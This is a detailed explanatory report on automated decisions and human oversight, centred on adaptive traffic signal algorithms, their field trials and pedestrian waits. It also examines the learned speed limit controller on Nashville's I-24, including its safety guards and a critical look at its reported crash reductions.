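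Organisations can also change how reviewers work. Green doubts that any design will fully solve the problem, but reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the same remedy, along with requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the algorithm as well as when they disagree, keeping workloads low enough that they have time to think, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. All of these take time, so an organisation with few good reviewers has to choose which decisions they review.

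### Sorting a loop's actions

The sorting starts with a list of actions, described by what they do to someone. "Refuse a claim above €10,000" is specific enough to judge, while "process claims" is not. Five questions then apply to each action:

1. How much harm could a mistake do to one person, and how much if the loop repeated it for a month?
2. Can someone reverse the action, and would that also repair the harm?
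3. How long can the action wait before the delay itself does harm?
4. Would an error show up without anyone going to look for it?
5. Can the person harmed object? They have to know about the action, know whom to contact and get an answer in time.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review them, as with Nashville's speed limits. The loop then has to act and log what it did, within fixed bounds that keep the worst result tolerable. If no bounds can do that, the action should not be automated.

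When there is time for human review, it helps to compare the possible answers. If one answer benefits the person affected, and the organisation can afford to give it wrongly, the software can give that answer without review and pass every other case to a person.

For the remaining actions, the software should recommend and a person should decide if a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can fully repair. The case for this is stronger when the error would stay hidden or the person harmed could not easily object. If the harm is moderate and someone is well placed to spot a mistake, the software can announce the action and carry it out after a delay unless that person vetoes it. Because silence counts as consent, the veto should go to someone with a reason to pay attention. The software can carry out minor, reversible actions without approval, provided it logs them.

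Green adds a check on the software, based on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over decisions that need little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without a recommendation from it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that its help improves the outcome.

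The answers will sometimes conflict, and no formula can weigh a small chance of serious harm against a thousand short delays. The law may also require a person to make some refusals, however those cases were sorted.

### Four invented cases

| | Green light extended by five seconds | Flat cooled by two degrees | €400 claim paid | €40,000 claim refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Others wait slightly longer | Discomfort, or illness for a frail tenant | The insurer loses up to €400 | The claimant may be unable to repair a home |
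| Reversible? | Lost time is gone, but little is at stake | Yes, within hours | Partly, if the insurer can recover the money | Late payment may not repair the harm |
| Time available | Seconds | Hours | Days | Days or weeks |
| Would an error show? | Only as a pattern in the log | Yes, to a tenant at home | Rarely, as few people report an overpayment | Rarely, unless the claimant objects |
| Can the person harmed object? | Only afterwards | Yes, with a working control | Yes, because the insurer runs the loop | In principle, with knowledge and effort |
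| Outcome | Act and log | Act after a delay, with a veto | Automate only the favourable answer | Recommend only |

When a traffic controller extends a green light by five seconds, nobody could approve the change in time, and a single extra wait of that length hardly matters. A hard limit has to handle the exceptions. For example, if a pedestrian has already waited 78 seconds at a crossing with an 80-second maximum, the controller must not extend the green. Repeated extensions are a bigger risk because the delays add up for traffic on the side road, so a person should decide how many extensions to allow per hour.

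Suppose heating software plans to let a flat cool from 20 to 18 degrees for the afternoon. The landlord's staff have time to review this, but only the tenant knows whether a baby is asleep in the bedroom. The tenant should therefore have the veto, perhaps through a message two hours ahead with a button to refuse. A tenant who is ill or tired of daily messages may not answer, and the flat will cool anyway. The landlord therefore also needs to set a minimum temperature as a hard limit, and should get explicit agreement from any tenant it knows to be at risk. A two-degree drop from 17 would be a different action and need its own assessment.

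Suppose that reviewing a €400 claim costs €30 and that 2% of such claims are invalid. Even perfect review would save the insurer only €8 per claim on average, and honest claimants would wait longer. The software can therefore pay these claims without human review, but not refuse them. Dishonest claimants may learn which claims go through, so the insurer should still check a random sample after payment.

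If the insurer automates only the payments, handlers see only the claims that the software would not pay, and they may start to treat a claim's arrival in their queue as a sign of fraud. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test the reviewers. The insurer can counter the handlers' suspicion by mixing in some claims that the software would have paid, without marking them.

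The €40,000 refusal needs a person's decision. A claimant who gives up after a wrongful refusal looks the same in the insurer's data as one who had no valid claim. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who use it, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. The insurer has days to decide, and the sum easily justifies an hour of a handler's time.

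The software's recommendations should depend on what the handler can check. The software can cite the document that shows whether the policy was in force on the day of the leak, and a handler can confirm that in a minute. Deciding whether the leak was sudden or gradual may require weighing photographs and a plumber's account. A recommendation on that question could sway the handler despite being hard to verify, so the software could gather the evidence without recommending an answer.

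The handler should record a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation, and give reasons whether they refuse or pay the claim. Targets must not reward refusals, particularly because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their employers first. Before relying on this arrangement, the insurer should test it on old claims that experts have settled carefully. Some handlers should work without the software during the test, so that the insurer can find out whether the recommendations help.

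## Traffic signals and the choice of who waits

A green light for one street means a red light for another, so a controller that shortens one person's wait often lengthens someone else's. Who waits depends on what the controller counts, how it weighs the counts and what limits engineers set. In trials on real roads, adaptive signals saved drivers a lot of time in some cases and slowed them down in others. Few of the trials measured the effects on pedestrians.

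### Adjusting a plan or making a schedule

SCOOT shifts its timing plan by only a few seconds at a time. This keeps neighbouring signals coordinated, but the plan can be slow to adjust to a sudden change in traffic. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, add that if the central computer of such a system fails, a large part of the network can stop adapting.

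Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, has a computer at each junction and does not work by adjusting a stored plan. *Optimizing for Everyone using Cooperative Adaptive Control* (Barlow and Kennett, 2019) describes how it works. The computer groups approaching vehicles into clusters and estimates when each cluster will arrive and how long it will take to pass. Every second, it searches for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay. It also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the vehicles it is about to release, so they can plan for traffic their own detectors have not yet registered.

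In an invented example, two cars are waiting on a side street and need 4 seconds of green. Ten cars on the main road will reach the junction in 5 seconds and need 20 seconds to pass. Changing the lights takes 5 seconds. If the side street goes first, the main road gets green after 9 seconds and its ten cars wait 4 seconds each, or 40 seconds in total. If the main road goes first, the two cars wait 30 seconds each, or 60 in total, so the side street goes first. If the ten cars were already at the stop line, letting the side street go first would make them wait 90 seconds in total, while letting the main road go first would make the two cars wait 50, so the main road would go first.

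The calculation covers only future delay, so two drivers who have already waited a minute and a half count the same as two who have just pulled up. Another cluster of vehicles on the main road could then extend the first pair's wait. A controller that minimises total delay therefore needs a separate limit on how long any one person waits.

### Max pressure, with numbers

Max-pressure control needs neither a stored plan nor a forecast. Traffic researchers adapted it from a 1992 method for sending data through radio networks. At each decision, the controller calculates a pressure for every group of movements that can safely have green together, and the group with the highest pressure gets it:

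pressure = sum, over all movements in the group, of *c* × (*u* − *d*)

Here *c* is the discharge rate, the number of vehicles per second that the movement can release on green. *u* is the number of vehicles waiting upstream to make the movement, and *d* is the number already queuing on the road ahead. If that road divides, the controller weights each queue by the share of traffic that usually joins it. For example, if half the traffic usually joins a queue of eight and half joins a queue of two, *d* is 5.

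Suppose approaches A and B can each release 0.5 vehicles a second. Approach A has 20 vehicles upstream and 5 downstream, so its pressure is 0.5 × (20 − 5) = 7.5. Approach B has 8 upstream and none downstream, so its pressure is 0.5 × (8 − 0) = 4, and the controller gives A the green light. If the number of vehicles downstream of A rose to 15, A's pressure would drop to 2.5 and B would get the green light instead. Subtracting the downstream queue makes the controller less likely to send vehicles into a road that has no room for them.

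Max pressure is popular with researchers because of a proof, published by Varaiya in 2013, that it can stop queues from growing without limit whenever any method of signal control can. The proof assumes that roads can hold any number of vehicles, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that the shares of traffic turning each way stay constant. It also concerns the average total queue, which can stay short while one driver waits a very long time. A side street with two cars has a pressure of 1, so it gets no green while the main road's pressure is higher.

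The sum does not include pedestrians. Whether 20 or 200 people are waiting to cross the road at approach A, which they can do while B has green, the pressures are still 7.5 and 4.

Engineers can change this by setting a maximum red time, which limits how long a crossing stays red. With a limit of 60 seconds, B and the crossing get green after a minute whatever the pressures are. If people need 15 seconds to cross and each of the two light changes takes 5 seconds, traffic on A stops for 25 seconds, in which about 12 vehicles could have gone through. Al Asif and colleagues describe a simulation of such a rule by Xu and colleagues, in which shorter limits cut pedestrians' delay substantially but let fewer vehicles through and increased vehicle delay.

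Another approach is to add the number of pedestrians to the sum, as Liu and colleagues did in a 2024 simulation. They used a multiplier between 0 and 1 because a crossing can release people much faster than a lane releases cars. If the crossing in the example can release one person a second and the multiplier is 0.2, the 20 pedestrians add 4 to B's pressure, which brings it to 8 and gives B the green. With a multiplier of 0.15, they add only 3, and A keeps the green. Whoever chooses the multiplier decides how much a pedestrian's wait matters, and probably few people outside the engineering office will hear of it.

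Liu and colleagues' version produced less total delay per person than the maximum-red rule. But a lone pedestrian at night adds only 0.2 to the sum and could still wait a long time while a steady stream of cars passes. A maximum red limits that wait, so a city that includes pedestrians in the sum still needs one.

Controllers can also take account of the number of people inside vehicles. Ahmed and colleagues' version multiplies each movement's pressure by the average number of people per vehicle. Suppose one of the eight vehicles on B is a bus carrying 41 people and the other seven are cars with only a driver. The average is six, so B's pressure rises from 4 to 24. With 1.2 people per car, A's rises only to 9. This favours the bus, as a city may well want, but the calculation still leaves out the people waiting on the kerb.

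### Controllers trained in simulation

Reinforcement learning differs from the methods above in that people write only the reward, and the controller learns the rule for choosing the next green. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller this way at Georgia Tech on a simulated four-way junction. Its inputs were the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current greens had lasted. It chose the next pair of movements from eight permitted pairs, and its reward fell as vehicle delay rose. Training took up to 5,000 simulated hours of traffic.

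Actuated signals extend or end a green by fixed rules when detectors register vehicles. In the simulation, the learned controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with actuated signals optimised for the same traffic.

The researchers also tested the controller on traffic patterns that were not used in training. A version trained on only one pattern did worse than the actuated signals for eastbound traffic when the test pattern was very different. A version trained on three patterns did better than the actuated signals on most movements, but drivers waited slightly longer at two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which depends on total delay, so saving one second for each of 600 drivers outweighs delaying each of 60 drivers by nine seconds. The reward did not include pedestrians, so nothing in training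 discouraged the controller from making them wait.

Results like these also depend on what the controller is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports another simulation of a single junction, in which a learned controller cut average delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timings and by 34.4% compared with actuated signals. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a city that already has actuated signals. Neither simulation shows what would happen with a broken detector or a lorry unloading in the left lane.

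### What happened on real roads

Surtrac's developers tested the system in 2012 at nine junctions in the East Liberty area of Pittsburgh. The US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* summarises the trial. Drivers timed journeys on the 12 busiest routes at four times of day, in March with the existing signals and in June with Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 26% and time spent waiting at lights by 41%. Travel time fell most at midday, by 33%, and least in the evening, by 18%.

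Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which should have made the result harder to achieve. But other things may also have changed between March and June, and the test drives covered only busy routes. Surtrac saved time overall, but some routes became slower at certain times of day, mostly those that the old timings had favoured at peak hours.

A later trial of Surtrac in Peterborough, Ontario, measured the side streets as well. Miovision, which sells the system, reports that the city alternated between Surtrac and its usual timetabled plans over two weeks in November 2021, so that each day of the week ran once under each system. At peak times, travel along the main road was 11% faster eastbound and 30% faster westbound with Surtrac, but delay on the side streets rose by an average of 63%, and at one junction it doubled.

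Miovision calls the longer side-street delay an "expected outcome" of giving more green time to the heavier flow. That may be reasonable, because far more vehicles use the main road. To judge whether it was fair, the council needed the number of vehicles and the seconds of delay on each street, not just percentages, since a 63% increase could mean 10 extra seconds or an extra minute. The council later approved a million dollars to extend the system.

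Adaptive control did worse in Omaha, Nebraska. Sharma, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor*, studied Intelight's system on two main roads. The first version, in June 2019, brought no improvement, so Intelight adjusted it and introduced a second version in January 2020. The city switched this version off for the first week of February and on again from 10 February, so researchers could compare it with the fixed plans in nearly the same season. The pandemic lockdown in March cut the study short.

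With the second version, the average westbound journey on Dodge Street took 5.7 minutes, compared with 4.8 under the fixed plans. Eastbound journeys also took longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The worst result was in the hour from 5 p.m., when westbound journeys took 8.5 minutes, up from 5.1. The city switched off adaptive control on Dodge Street in the evening peak.

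At most times of day, delay rose on both Dodge Street and its side streets. During the evening peak, drivers on side streets waited less because the adaptive system used shorter cycles, but drivers on Dodge Street waited much longer. The system also shortened its cycles when the lockdown emptied the roads. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it could adjust to unusual conditions but could not outperform well-timed fixed plans when traffic followed its usual pattern.

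City staff also noted that public complaints had not increased, so an authority that relied on complaints to monitor its signals would have missed a journey that had become two-thirds longer. Staff found it hard to understand how the system chose the offsets between neighbouring signals, which would have made the cause harder to find.

Two evaluations of SynchroGreen, an adaptive signal system in Champaign, Illinois, gave different results. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues (2019) first compared its performance in 2015 with data from 2013, before it was installed. Of 83 lane groups, 41% had improved and 29% had got worse. In 2017 they compared a period in February and March, when the system was off, with a period in April, when it was on. Only 5% of 56 lane groups did better with the system on, and 63% did worse. The supplier had retuned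 the system between the evaluations, so the change in method may explain only part of the difference.

The 2017 data also showed that drivers on Kirby Avenue, a side street, waited in the evening peak while green time on the main road went unused. Between 40% and 62% of Kirby Avenue's green phases in that period were too short to clear the queue. The same thing happened when a concert brought extra traffic. The state transport department shut the system down in May 2017, mainly because it was unsure about maintenance and about what would happen if the system failed. Injury crashes had fallen since the installation, but there were too few to rule out chance.

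### Testing with the system on and off

The fixed plans in Omaha and Champaign were good. Benekohal and colleagues describe the Champaign plan as close to the best its type of system could achieve. An adaptive system has less to gain where engineers have already fitted the timings to regular weekday traffic, and more where traffic is erratic or nobody has updated the plan for years. Eindhoven's figure of a 3% performance loss per year implies that a plan would be about 14% worse after five years without maintenance. A supplier who compares a new system with a neglected plan will report a gain that the city might have got by retiming its signals.

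Retiming is also cheaper. Sharma and colleagues cite costs of up to $4,500 per junction, compared with $6,000 to $65,000 for adaptive control. But engineers usually have to retime signals every three to five years, so a city without the staff to do it may still be better off with an adaptive system.

A fair test therefore starts with freshly retimed fixed plans. The city then alternates between these and adaptive control day by day, as Peterborough did, so that weather, roadworks and school holidays affect both. Two weeks is short, because each system runs for only seven days and one crash or snowfall can distort a seventh of its results. The test should cover every approach and crossing. Averages over test drives may hide differences between the systems. In trials behind the Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*,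 these averages did not distinguish adaptive from ordinary coordinated operation on every route.

Switching the system on and off from day to day cannot show slower effects. If a faster main road attracts more drivers over several months, some of the time saved will disappear, and the extra traffic will also be there on the days when the system is off. To measure this, a city has to keep counting traffic after the test, ideally also on comparable roads without the new signals.

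Most recent reports from real junctions give too little detail to judge the result. According to Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads* (August 2026), Israel's national transport infrastructure company has installed about 170 AI-based adaptive signals and measured an average saving of 25 seconds per vehicle at 25 junctions. The article does not describe the comparison behind this figure or mention pedestrians. One of the company's managers points out that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses them at the next.

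The authorities in Tees Valley, in north-east England, report that drivers saved about 5,000 hours in a year at six of the busiest points, according to tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb* (2026). That is about 2.3 hours a day at each point, or an average of 0.4 seconds per vehicle if 20,000 vehicles a day passed each one. The article also says congestion fell by up to 50% at key junctions, which is hard to reconcile with the time saved without knowing how many vehicles the authorities counted. In Queensland, the City of Moreton Bay had no results yet from its planned trial at a single junction when Information Age's *AI-powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* described it.

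Max-pressure control has had few field trials. Al Asif and colleagues report that a version based on travel times made journeys 4% faster than under optimised fixed timings. A related method generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, although it did not account for the downstream queue, which distinguishes max pressure from simpler rules. A 4% gain over a good plan is useful, but much smaller than the gains learned controllers achieve in simulations.

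### How long people on foot wait

*Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk* (Ostrow, 2018), an article on a Seattle news site, details pedestrians' complaints about the SCOOT signals on Mercer Street. It describes people who pressed the button and then saw the signals skip their turn, and others who faced a red figure while cars going the same way had green. The city did not measure pedestrian delay, so a system that saved drivers one minute and delayed each pedestrian by two would have counted as a success. Ostrow offers photographs and observations rather than measured waits, and some of the faults could come from local settings instead of SCOOT itself.

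Adaptive signals might lengthen these waits because each change of lights wastes a few seconds, so in heavy traffic a controller can move more vehicles by making the cycle longer. With four changes of 5 seconds each, a 60-second cycle loses a third of its time and a 120-second cycle loses a sixth. For a pedestrian who arrives at a random moment, the average wait is (*C* − *W*)² ÷ 2*C*, where *C* is the cycle length and *W* is the time during which people may start to cross. If *W* is 10 seconds, the average wait is 21 seconds for a 60-second cycle and 50 seconds for a 120-second cycle. If the controller skips the pedestrian's turn, the wait increases by a full cycle.

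Whether adaptive control lengthens the cycle depends on the traffic and the settings. In Omaha, cycles were mostly longer than under the fixed plans, but shorter in the evening peak. Ostrow quotes guidance from an association of American city transport officials that adaptive signals should vary their cycle length only a little, and that they suit suburbs and event venues better than city streets.

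*Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, 2026) estimates waits at 168 junctions in Sydney. Pedestrians would wait an average of 39.8 seconds per crossing if they all obeyed the signal, while vehicles wait 10.4 seconds. Some people cross on red, so the actual average for pedestrians is closer to 29.8 seconds. These figures show how unevenly a city can divide waiting time, but Levinson did not compare adaptive with fixed signals, so the gap cannot be attributed to adaptive control.

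Levinson also calculated what would happen at 95 of the junctions if the signals aimed to serve pedestrians within 30 seconds of the first request. Pedestrians would save 440 hours, while vehicles would lose 886, or 1,063 hours of their occupants' time at 1.2 people per vehicle. The change is therefore worthwhile only if an hour of pedestrians' waiting counts at least 2.42 times as much as an hour of vehicle occupants' time. Some people would accept that weighting because pedestrians stand in the rain and a long wait tempts them to cross on red, but others would not, and the question can't be settled with a traffic model. At 29 of the 95 junctions, however, both groups would save time, so a city could start there without deciding whose time matters more.

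Engineers reply that a well-designed adaptive system can account for pedestrians. Barlow and Kennett explain that Surtrac can include them in its schedule and guarantee a maximum wait. At most Surtrac junctions, at least one crossing shows a walk signal without anyone pressing a button. In Quincy, Massachusetts, cameras count the people waiting, and at some crossings they outnumber vehicles at certain times of day. Elsewhere Surtrac often has only a push button, which registers that someone is waiting but not how many people are.

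This answers the claim that adaptive signals must neglect pedestrians. The complaint that they often do remains open, because Barlow and Kennett give no measured pedestrian waits and the published results from Pittsburgh and Peterborough cover only vehicles. A city can find out for its own streets by recording the time from each button press to the next green figure, with the adaptive system on and off. These records would miss people who don't press the button, so a few hours of counting by hand or camera would also help.

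Once a city has decided who should wait less, it can program that choice into the signal controller. Eindhoven, for example, limits the wait for pedestrians and cyclists to 80 seconds. San Jose gives buses priority at its signals and says its routes are 20% faster as a result, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*. Bus priority may make people on other streets or at crossings wait longer, and the city should measure that as well.

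### The conflict monitor

A traffic signal must never give green to two streams of traffic that would collide, whatever method chooses the next green. The first protection is in the controller. For example, the software that Kwesiga and colleagues trained could select only pairs of movements that are safe together, and it had to complete the minimum green and clearance times before changing. A programming error or electrical fault can defeat such rules, so signal cabinets commonly contain a second protection called a conflict monitor.

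A conflict monitor is a separate device that measures the voltage on the circuits feeding the lamps. It compares the lit lamps with a stored list of greens that may appear together. If two greens not on the list stay lit together for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and makes the signals flash. The signals usually keep flashing until a technician finds the fault. Many monitors also react when a signal shows no light at all or the yellow is too short.

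The monitor works equally well with SCOOT, Surtrac or a learned controller because it checks only the lamps. An authority can therefore try a new algorithm without first proving that it will never output conflicting greens. The authority must still make sure the stored list is correct, since the monitor will allow a dangerous combination if somebody has entered it as safe.

Like South Holland's safety algorithm, the monitor cannot detect an unfair wait. When drivers on Kirby Avenue queued while the main road's green went unused, every combination of lamps was safe. The combinations are also safe when a signal skips a pedestrian's turn or keeps a side street on red for ten minutes. A pedestrian green that is too brief for an older person to cross may also go undetected, because no two greens conflict while it is lit.

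Catching these failures requires a clock for each approach and crossing that starts when someone begins to wait and forces a green when the wait reaches the maximum red time. Engineers often put that limit in the same program that chooses the greens, where one bad update could disable it. SCOOT's 2016 fault with minimum stage lengths shows that time limits in software do fail. A separate timer would be safer. Without one, the authority can have another computer read the signal logs every night and list each wait that exceeded the limit.

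## A learned controller for speed limits near Nashville

Most of the evidence on learned traffic controllers comes from simulators, but the system on Interstate 24 began controlling real traffic on 8 March 2024. Its 67 controllers each set the speed limit on one overhead sign along 17 miles of road, with 34 signs westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The aim is to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. Fixed rules restrict each choice and correct it before it appears on a sign.

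### How the controller picks a limit

Each controller uses five numbers. The first two are traffic speed and occupancy at the radar sensor just past its sign. Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles are in front of the sensor, so it rises as traffic gets denser. The next two are the same measurements for the next sign upstream, and the fifth is the limit the program has just chosen for the next sign downstream. The program averages the measurements over 90 seconds, which smooths out noise but delays the response to a sudden queue.

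All 67 controllers use the same trained policy, so two signs with the same inputs are treated the same way. No controller has data on traffic several miles ahead. A distant queue affects a controller only through the fifth number, as each lowered limit influences the next one upstream.

During training, the policy earned a reward with three parts:

reward = *w*₁ × adaptability + *w*₂ × safety + *w*₃ × mobility

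The adaptability part penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety part favours limits that step down smoothly before the back of a queue. The mobility part favours high limits when traffic allows them, because otherwise a controller could show 30 mph all day with little penalty. None of the three parts counts crashes. The weights *w* set how much each part matters, and Zhang and colleagues refer readers to an earlier paper, *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023), for their values.

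The researchers trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch with a busy on-ramp. Each simulation had an hour of heavy traffic to build up a queue, then an hour with half as much traffic to let it clear. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each car that obeys also slows the cars behind it. They then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the whole westbound road. In simulations of an earlier version, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), a safety measure improved by 31% to 33% while delay rose by 5% to 6.5%.

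The team trained the controller in simulation partly out of necessity. Construction delays left them without working signs and sensors, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) advises other agencies, based on this experience, to get reliable data from the road before building the model.

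### The mask and the guards

A reward discourages bad choices in training but cannot rule them out on the road. American rules for traffic signs allow a drop of at most 10 mph between one sign and the next when the signs are slowing traffic down. Engineers enforced this with action masking, in which software removes forbidden options before the controller picks. An option is forbidden if

limit > limit at the next sign downstream + 10 mph

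If the next sign downstream shows 30, the controller can choose only 30 or 40. Because the program works upstream, one sign at 30 caps the three before it at 40, 50 and 60, over about a mile and a half. Limits can rise by any amount where traffic speeds up again.

Three guards then correct the controller's choice. The first is speed matching, which the control centre wanted so that drivers could make sense of the limits. It applies only when the controller picks 30 or 70 mph. For 30, the guard substitutes the traffic speed rounded up to the next ten, without breaking the 10 mph rule. It does the same for 70 if occupancy has reached a set threshold.

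The second guard caps each sign at its maximum, which is 70 mph on most of the road but 65 or 55 in places. Operators can set their own maximum during roadworks. The third guard removes any "bounce", a single sign that shows a higher limit than both its neighbours. It lowers that sign to the higher of the two neighbouring limits, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

In an invented example, traffic is queued at sign 1 and also slow at sign 5. Sign 4 has a maximum of 55. The program works from sign 1 to sign 5, while drivers pass the signs in the opposite order.

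| Sign | Traffic speed (mph) | Highest limit the mask allows | Controller picks | After speed matching | After maximum | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 58 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 36 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At sign 2, speed matching raises the limit from 30 to 40 because traffic there is moving at 36. Traffic at sign 3 is fast enough for a higher limit, but the mask allows nothing above 50. Sign 4 drops from 60 to its maximum of 55, and then to 50 because it would otherwise be higher than both neighbouring signs. Drivers therefore see 40, 50, 50, 40 and 30.

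These rules do not catch some errors. Speed matching does not check choices of 40, 50 or 60 against the traffic. The program also fills gaps in the sensor data with estimates, so after a sensor failure a sign could show 60 shortly before a queue without breaking any rule.

The order of the corrections also matters. Because the program applies the maximums after the mask, the published design would allow a sign showing 70 directly before one capped at 55, a drop of 15 mph, unless a sign capped at 65 stood between them. The 10 mph rule may not cover a permanent change of limit in free-flowing traffic, but anyone who adds a correction should check whether it can undo an earlier one. On I-24, the control centre's own software checks the limits against the constraints again before posting them.

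### From shadow running to the road

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the learned controller was in shadow running, which means it computed speed limits from live data but did not display them. An older program with hand-written rules controlled the signs. Engineers could compare how soon each would have lowered the limits after a crash, but they could not find out how drivers would respond to the learned controller's limits, because no driver saw them.

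New versions go through a similar process. Developers at Vanderbilt University first debug the software with live data, then run it in shadow mode for about a month. They then run acceptance tests, in which they connect it to the control centre's software and check its responses against a list. The state's transport department then puts it into operation, and Vanderbilt runs a copy, called a production mirror, to monitor the live system and deal with disruptions quickly. All 16 releases up to December 2024 went through this process. The month in shadow mode covers many rush hours but may not include a snowstorm or a major pile-up.

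According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy can change only between releases. But the Tennessee Department of Transportation writes that the system is "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". The department may mean that engineers use data from the road to improve later versions. A buyer who gets such an answer should ask for the policy's version number and the date it last changed.

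The researchers also tested the live controller's warnings. If a car slowed to below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have been showing 30 when the car passed it. Using the controller's own radar data, they estimated that the sign gave this warning 98.0% of the time. The estimate fell to 88.6% when they used a separate network of 276 cameras, which covers about four miles of the road and records speeds in much finer detail.

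The old program, running in shadow on the same 15 weekday mornings, would have given 74.4% of the warnings. Both rarely gave false warnings. When the researchers gave the learned controller camera data instead of radar, its score rose to 94.0%, so coarse sensor data accounted for about half of the missed warnings. Better sensors might help as much as more training. An authority that tests a controller only with the controller's own sensors will miss errors of this kind.

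### What "98% of the time" leaves out

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy operates up to 98% of the time and the guards override it the rest of the time. That figure excludes signs whose maximum speed limit is below 70 mph. With all signs included, the guards left the policy's choice unchanged in 81.3% of westbound decisions and 87.4% of eastbound ones.

| Share of decisions in which the policy's choice stood | Westbound | Eastbound |
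|---|---|---|
| All signs, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Without low-maximum signs, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Without low-maximum signs, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Six of the 34 westbound signs have a maximum below 70 mph, and there is a reasonable case for excluding them. The researchers trained every controller as if it could show 70, so in light traffic a controller at a sign capped at 55 picks 70 and the guard corrects it. If all the corrections of this type were at those six signs, the guard changed about 91% of their decisions. The corrections are harmless, but they mean the policy does not really control those signs in normal traffic.

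The peak-hour figures are more informative because many of the other decisions leave the limit at its maximum on a clear road. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven even without the low-maximum signs, mostly through speed matching. Decisions also count as the policy's own when the mask restricted its choices, as sign 3 would in the invented example, where the mask had ruled out 60 and 70.

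A high share shows that the policy rarely broke the rules, but its speed limits could still have been poor. Gigax nevertheless presents the figure as "98% effectiveness" in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. A controller that showed 70 mph beside a queue could score well on this measure if the guards didn't catch it.

### Did crashes fall by 26%, 14% or neither?

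The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports a preliminary 26% reduction in the crash rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports 14%. Both figures appear to come from the same counts for the years before and after the signs came into use on 20 June 2023.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
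|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sign showing a lowered limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Nearest sign at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The researchers could argue that crashes near lowered signs would otherwise also have risen by 12%, but that would make the reduction 23.5%. The 14% is correct for the first row, but the federal summary's headline applies it to the whole corridor, where total crashes hardly changed. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by 5% to 6%.

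The split between the first two rows is also uncertain. There were no signs in the year before, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to estimate which signs would have shown a lowered limit. If that estimate doesn't match how the signs actually operate, crashes move from one row to the other without any change in safety. Crashes in the first row fell from about 221 a year to 190. Even if crashes happened independently of each other, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

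The results for that year also can't be credited to the learned controller, because the older program ran the signs until March 2024 and the learned one ran them for only about 28% of the year. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's figures by phase, which come from a different crash database, don't show a clear difference between the two either. Compared with the same months in earlier years, crashes fell by 18% in the first three months after the signs came on, by 1% in the next five and by 16% in the ten months under the learned controller. In that last phase, crashes with serious injuries rose from 27 to 30.

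As in Surtrac's Pittsburgh trial, the new control system may not have been the only change between the two periods. On I-24, signs that close individual lanes came into use on the same day as the variable limits. Authorities also tend to choose roads that have had unusually bad years, and such roads often improve the next year without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean.

Comparing I-24 with similar roads helps with some of these problems. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used other interstates around Nashville to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs. They found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes than expected, and 3.8% fewer crashes that caused only property damage. One would expect signs that warn of queues to have a larger effect on rear-end crashes. In two years of data before and after, secondary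 crashes (those that follow from an earlier one) also fell by 18%, from 213 to 174. Zhang and colleagues had reported a 50% fall using a single year of data on either side.

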